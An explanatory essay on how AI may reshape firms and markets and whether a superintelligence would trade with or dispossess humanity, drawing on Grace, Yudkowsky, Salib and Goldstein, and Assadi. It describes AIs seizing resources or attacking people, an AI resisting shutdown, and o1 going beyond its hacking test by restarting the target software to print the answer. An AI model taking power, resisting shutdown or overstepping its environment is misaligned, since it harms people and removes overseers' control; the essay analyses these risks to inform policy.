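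*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine central control. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never collect all the knowledge they need, because it is scattered among people on the spot. The paper gives the example of a café chain whose local managers know their neighbourhoods' tastes. If this knowledge can't be transferred, it is better for the managers to own the cafés. They then have more reason to learn what customers like, because they can still profit from that knowledge if they fall out with the chain.

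AI can turn this knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and it lets headquarters process more data at once. In the model, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

There are *N* managers, and headquarters can coordinate *K* cafés. An extra investment becomes *λ* times more valuable when headquarters coordinates the cafés. Without headquarters, a manager could get a fraction *α* of the investment's uncoordinated value.

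Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 50 of them, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only if coordination makes investments about 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of this in older technology. In the 1980s, headquarters software at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. This fits the prediction, but it is at most evidence of what earlier information technology did, and capable AI may have different effects.

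The case for central ownership may be stronger when the managers are AIs, since a loyal copy doesn't need to own a café to care about its success. Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about work in general, arguing that the obstacles to very large firms seem to come from human nature. They describe a model in which the economy suddenly switches from many specialised firms to a few large ones across many industries once holding many capabilities becomes cheap enough.

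Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons for making decisions locally in an economy run entirely by AI. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait for instructions from Earth. But the rover and its controllers can still have the same owner, so communication delays are a stronger reason for local decisions than for separate firms.

### The case for cheaper markets

Other researchers expect AI to make markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents may be able to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. They expect large shifts in which things firms make themselves and which they buy. But cheap agents can also create new costs, for example by flooding employers with job applications. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes a future in which agents faithfully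 represent people and negotiate for them.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues more directly that firms may become smaller. AI makes markets cheaper, and it also makes knowledge go out of date faster, so maintaining a wide range of skills in one company costs more. The effect would be uneven, because a firm that depends on a complicated record system may find it too expensive to switch.

*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for fields like accounting and law. Customers used to buy the whole package because separate components were hard to combine. If an agent can now combine them cheaply, customers will pay only for the parts it can't easily put together. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that even if contracts become cheaper, somebody still has to defend the result and take responsibility for it.

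These are mostly theoretical predictions, and both costs could fall at once. Coase's comparison suggests that the outcome may change over time. Markets may benefit first, because an agent can find suppliers and compare prices even if nobody would trust copies of it to run a conglomerate. If AIs become reliably loyal, a single firm can remove conflicts of interest between its parts, whereas agents trading for different owners still have reasons to hide information. This would favour Wei Dai's large firm, but perhaps only slightly, because the newest models already miss very few worthwhile deals.

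Even a single giant firm might use many unequal AI systems. It would keep a small model if that model made good use of its hardware, as in the earlier test for replacement. But the small model would have no separate owner who could refuse a task or claim a share of the gain.

If markets were cheap to use, more owners would stay separate, but they might all use copies of the same frontier model. In the interview with Krier, Fradkin mentioned work on auctions in which AI models bid for jobs. The owner of a weaker model could win business in such a market by charging less for simple work, or by serving customers who do not want to share private data with the company behind the strongest model.

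## Ants, sunlight and a stronger party that need not trade

The owner of a weaker model can win business partly because the law stops stronger companies from taking the owner's computers. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might be able to ignore the law. Those who doubt that such an AI would trade with humanity often point out that we don't trade with ants.

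### The work ants could do

In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) asks why we don't. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops and carry glue to cracks that nobody can reach. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. Grace guesses that $5 would draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is probably more than the weight of the crumbs that fall on a small cafeteria's floor. If a million ants can do as much, they could clean that floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

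We can kill ants and take their crumbs, but we can't force them to do work such as cleaning a pipe. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and because they may not be able to remember a promise. Both sides would gain if ants could understand even a very simple message, such as that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden.

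AI can talk to people, so the communication barrier that hinders trade with ants would not apply. Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, since ants can do things that we can't. But people might keep some niche uses for a while.

Communication may not be enough for trade, however. One reader objected that people already communicate with dogs and horses well enough to get a lot of work out of them, and that some animals understand payment, yet people own them instead of trading with them. A film star like Lassie gets a biscuit, even if her trainer earns millions. When animals don't cooperate, people breed more obedient ones or use another species.

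Another reader replied that better communication would still lead to some trades. They would gladly give a dog extra treats to stop eating deer droppings, because the habit can lead to expensive vet visits. But the owner would still decide how many treats to offer, and the dog could not trade with anyone else. Communication makes a deal possible, but the weaker side also needs some way to refuse a bad one.

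Ants might also be harder to replace than people. Nobody can build a reliable robot the size of an ant, but a superintelligence might be able to build machines that do everything a person can.

The deal over the kitchen also differs from ordinary trade if we would kill the ants for staying, and Ricardo's argument does not cover deals made under threat. The ants would be better off accepting than dying, but perhaps worse off than if we had left them alone.

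### Half a billionth of the Sun's output

In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system would not lead a superintelligence to leave Earth alone. If it surrounded the Sun with a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that captures all the Sun's light, leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. Yudkowsky compares asking for this light to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with $170 billion, for $77, and argues that being able to spare the money easily gives Arnault no reason to hand it over.

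Humanity could offer something in return for sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth $77 to Arnault, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence could likewise use Earth's sunlight to make things for itself. It would have a commercial reason to leave us the light only if people could use that light to make something it valued more than what it could make itself. This resembles the earlier test of whether a small model should keep its hardware.

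The superintelligence would give up so little sunlight by sparing Earth that people would not have to offer much in return. Anything worth more than half a billionth of its income would be enough, as long as the superintelligence could not get the same thing for less. But sparing Earth would also mean giving up the use of the planet's materials.

Some readers thought Arnault was a poor example, because he has given about $100 million to charity and because people would be asking to keep their sunlight, not to receive a gift. One reader thought he would probably pay $77 to save an alien species from extinction. Yudkowsky answered that he only meant to show that being rich doesn't make someone want to spend money on a particular thing. If a superintelligence did care about people, it would need little of the solar system's energy to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800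 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing their food takes much more.

The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want nearly all the energy it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because companies earn more from AIs that work harder on difficult problems, and would replace one that wanted only a few gigawatts. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which took a hacking test in 2024. The software it was supposed to attack failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured system, started a new copy of the software and made it print the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task but is only weak evidence about how much energy a future AI would want.

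### When taking pays more than trading

Yudkowsky explains Ricardo's result with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia sells Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. At the highest price Sylvania could accept, Freedonia would work 22 hours, 4 fewer than without trade.

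Now suppose that an hour of work needs the same amount of land in both countries, and that Freedonia has plenty of workers but no spare land. If it took Sylvania's land, it would have room for another 50 hours of work, enough to make about 58 more hot dogs and 58 more buns. Trade would save Freedonia at most 4 hours, so it could gain far more by conquest if conquest took few resources.

In general, the stronger party does better by trading only if

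*G* > *pV* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*D*

*G* is the stronger party's gain from trade, and *V* is the value to it of what it could take. *C* is its loss from making the attempt, *p* is the chance of success, and *D* is the extra loss if the attempt fails. The amounts have to cover the whole future, because conquest would end trade that could otherwise continue for years.

Suppose the stronger party would gain 10 from trade. It could instead take resources worth 100, at a cost of 40 and with no risk of failure.

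| Situation | Gain from trade | Net gain from taking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 60 | Take |
| Trade is worth 70 | 70 | 60 | Trade |
| Fighting destroys 60 per cent of the resources | 10 | 0 | Trade |
| Taking fails one time in ten, with an extra loss of 500 | 10 | 0 | Trade |
| Other powerful parties impose a penalty of 55 | 10 | 5 | Trade |
| Same penalty, but the stronger party no longer needs the trade | 0 | 5 | Take |

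As an AI becomes more capable, it may gain more from taking than from trading, because it could make better use of the weaker party's resources, defeat that party with fewer losses and produce for itself what it used to buy. Taking Earth's sunlight would require almost no extra effort, because a shell around the Sun would block the light without any attack on Earth. To change that, people would have to make building the shell difficult or risky before it was finished.

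Even when war would be destructive enough that both sides prefer peace, the weaker side may not keep much. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example in which people and AI are equally strong and war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 79.2 per cent from war and people could expect 0.8 per cent. Both sides would still prefer peace, but people might get anywhere from 0.8 to 20.8 per cent. The split would depend on bargaining, as it does in a market.

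### Trade and dispossession in North America

Yudkowsky also points to the European colonisation of the Americas, where Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than their land to Europeans. Europeans traded with Native Americans for goods such as furs and deerskins, but they also took most of the land.

In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021) reject the idea that settlers found an empty continent. Indigenous nations claimed all of it, farmed on a large scale and traded over long distances, and European colonists adopted some of their currencies. The early United States recognised these nations as sovereign and made treaties with them over land. During the nineteenth century, its courts, Congress, presidents and army changed the rules in favour of settlers, and treaty-making ended in 1871.

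In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Anderson and McChesney explain the shift towards violence by comparing the costs of fighting and negotiating. According to The American Conservative's summary, violence became more likely when fighting became cheaper, while clear land rights made it easier to negotiate. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* applies the same reasoning to conflicts between Indigenous nations.

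Between 1790 and 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans each decade than it fought battles with them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The International Center for Law & Economics' essay on *Raid or Trade?* puts the turning point at about 1830.

One explanation is the standing army that the United States built up for its war with Mexico in the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The army shifted much of that cost to taxpayers, which lowered *C* in the inequality for the settlers who stood to gain *V*.

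Counting treaties makes the early period look more peaceful than it was, because a treaty could result from a threat. Carlos and colleagues describe a range from free exchange to outright theft. The Cherokee had treaties with the federal government and had taken up more intensive farming, as Thomas Jefferson had wanted. Andrew Jackson's government still took their land and sent them to what is now Oklahoma in the 1830s, before the war with Mexico. Carlos and colleagues also find that Indigenous nations lost land faster where neighbouring counties had more settlers.

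Taking land could also harm the stronger side. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that the removal of the Cherokee made other nations less willing to trust American offers and so made later wars worse. Assadi also points out that even conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Spanish conquistadors left some property to the people they conquered.

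The clearest exception Assadi knows of is Tasmania, where British colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population in the nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors from their land. Assadi thinks this happened because the Tasmanians were far behind in technology and had no central authority the colonists could negotiate with. This suggests that people would be in most danger if a very powerful group of AIs appeared suddenly and had never shared laws or institutions with people.

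### Contracts between people and AI

Salib and Goldstein want people and AI to start sharing such institutions through the law. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can shut it down if it pursues goals of its own. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people another reason to shut it down.

They describe the problem as a game. If people and AI both attack, each side gets 1,000. If they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack.

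Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each such exchange earns each side 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

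This total gives later gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only when the discount is small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. The discount must therefore be below about 20 per cent a year with daily exchanges, or 0.06 per cent a year with yearly ones. A constant risk that people will soon have nothing left to sell would have the same effect as a discount.

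The model also assumes that an attacker gets 5,000 and nothing more. But an AI that could run the economy alone would go on producing after it won, and would lose only what it gained from dealing with people. In Restrepo's model, the owners of compute gained nothing from dealing with people at competitive prices.

Even if peace is worth more than 5,000, each side may attack because it fears the other will. If peace is worth 5,001, a 0.1 per cent chance that the other side is about to attack makes attacking the better choice. If peace is worth 10,000, the chance would have to be about 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

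The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and needs somebody to maintain its servers. If it is short of chips, it may benefit from hiring people, who don't need chips to live, and paying them partly in energy. If it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A superintelligence that wants all the Sun's light would be short of energy.

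Salib and Goldstein expect more powerful AIs to face fewer such shortages, since they might invent working fusion reactors. They also expect the gain from trade to grow as the AI's time becomes more valuable. In the earlier example of two models, however, the frontier model gained no more from trade when it became a hundred times faster, while the amount it could have produced on the small model's hardware rose a hundredfold. Growing power can therefore strengthen the incentive to take the weaker party's resources, even while trade remains worthwhile.

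Rights could also make AI more dangerous, because an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer feared war or gained from trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and they would punish attempts to gain too much power. They also suggest preparing a way to cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacks, which would probably hurt the AI more than people.

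They argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict, because in their model a fairly powerful AI without rights attacks anyway. But a later war could be much harder for people to win. One critic of the proposal expects AIs to use their rights to become too powerful, and would withhold property rights for now.

### Whether powerful AIs would protect people's property

Under Assadi's proposal, people could live on income from land and shares while AIs did all the work, even if people had nothing useful to sell. The AIs would leave this property alone because each of them would also own property, and would worry that if people could lose theirs, its own might be next.

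Assadi compares this to Alaska's position. Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because people everywhere would then feel their own property was unsafe, and would work and invest less. As evidence, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property after 1917, when Russian industrial output fell by about 80 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy was not the only cause.

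In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked Assadi why AIs would not take property from those who no longer did anything useful, since the AIs that still worked would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that even working AIs would expect newer models to make them obsolete one day, and would want to keep what they had earned. This assumes that AI keeps improving and that owners can't just upgrade their old models. Assadi suggested that if AIs could be upgraded indefinitely, people might be too, but Filan thought software would be much easier to upgrade than a human brain.

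*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. People don't think a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs, or refuse to do business with him for it. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to see who is trustworthy, and then they would not need to judge each other by how they had treated people.

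The history of the United States supports part of this reply. Carlos and colleagues show that settlers' property rights grew stronger as the country increasingly disregarded those of Indigenous nations. Taking Indigenous land evidently did not make settlers afraid to invest in their own farms. A society can keep property secure for some people while taking it from others, provided that everyone knows who belongs to which group.

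Assadi doubts that the line between AIs and people would be so clear. If many kinds of AI work alongside people in the same companies and own property under the same laws, an alliance of all AIs against all people is only one of many possible alliances. He also doubts that AIs could easily verify each other's intentions. He adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far better organised. But Amazon and the ice-cream seller are both subject to a government that is stronger than either. People would need something similar, such as a group of AIs willing to defend the law against any AI that broke it.

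Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to take everything, because no other party could then punish it. Assadi puts the chance of AI improving its own software rapidly enough for this to happen at 5 to 10 per cent, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether one AI would dominate. In the interview with Filan, Assadi said that it made no sense to give property to models like Claude Opus 4.5, and that AIs should first have goals that persist from one situation to the next. The proposal would therefore work only if AIs acquired such goals, and a stake in the legal system, before any of them could safely ignore that system.
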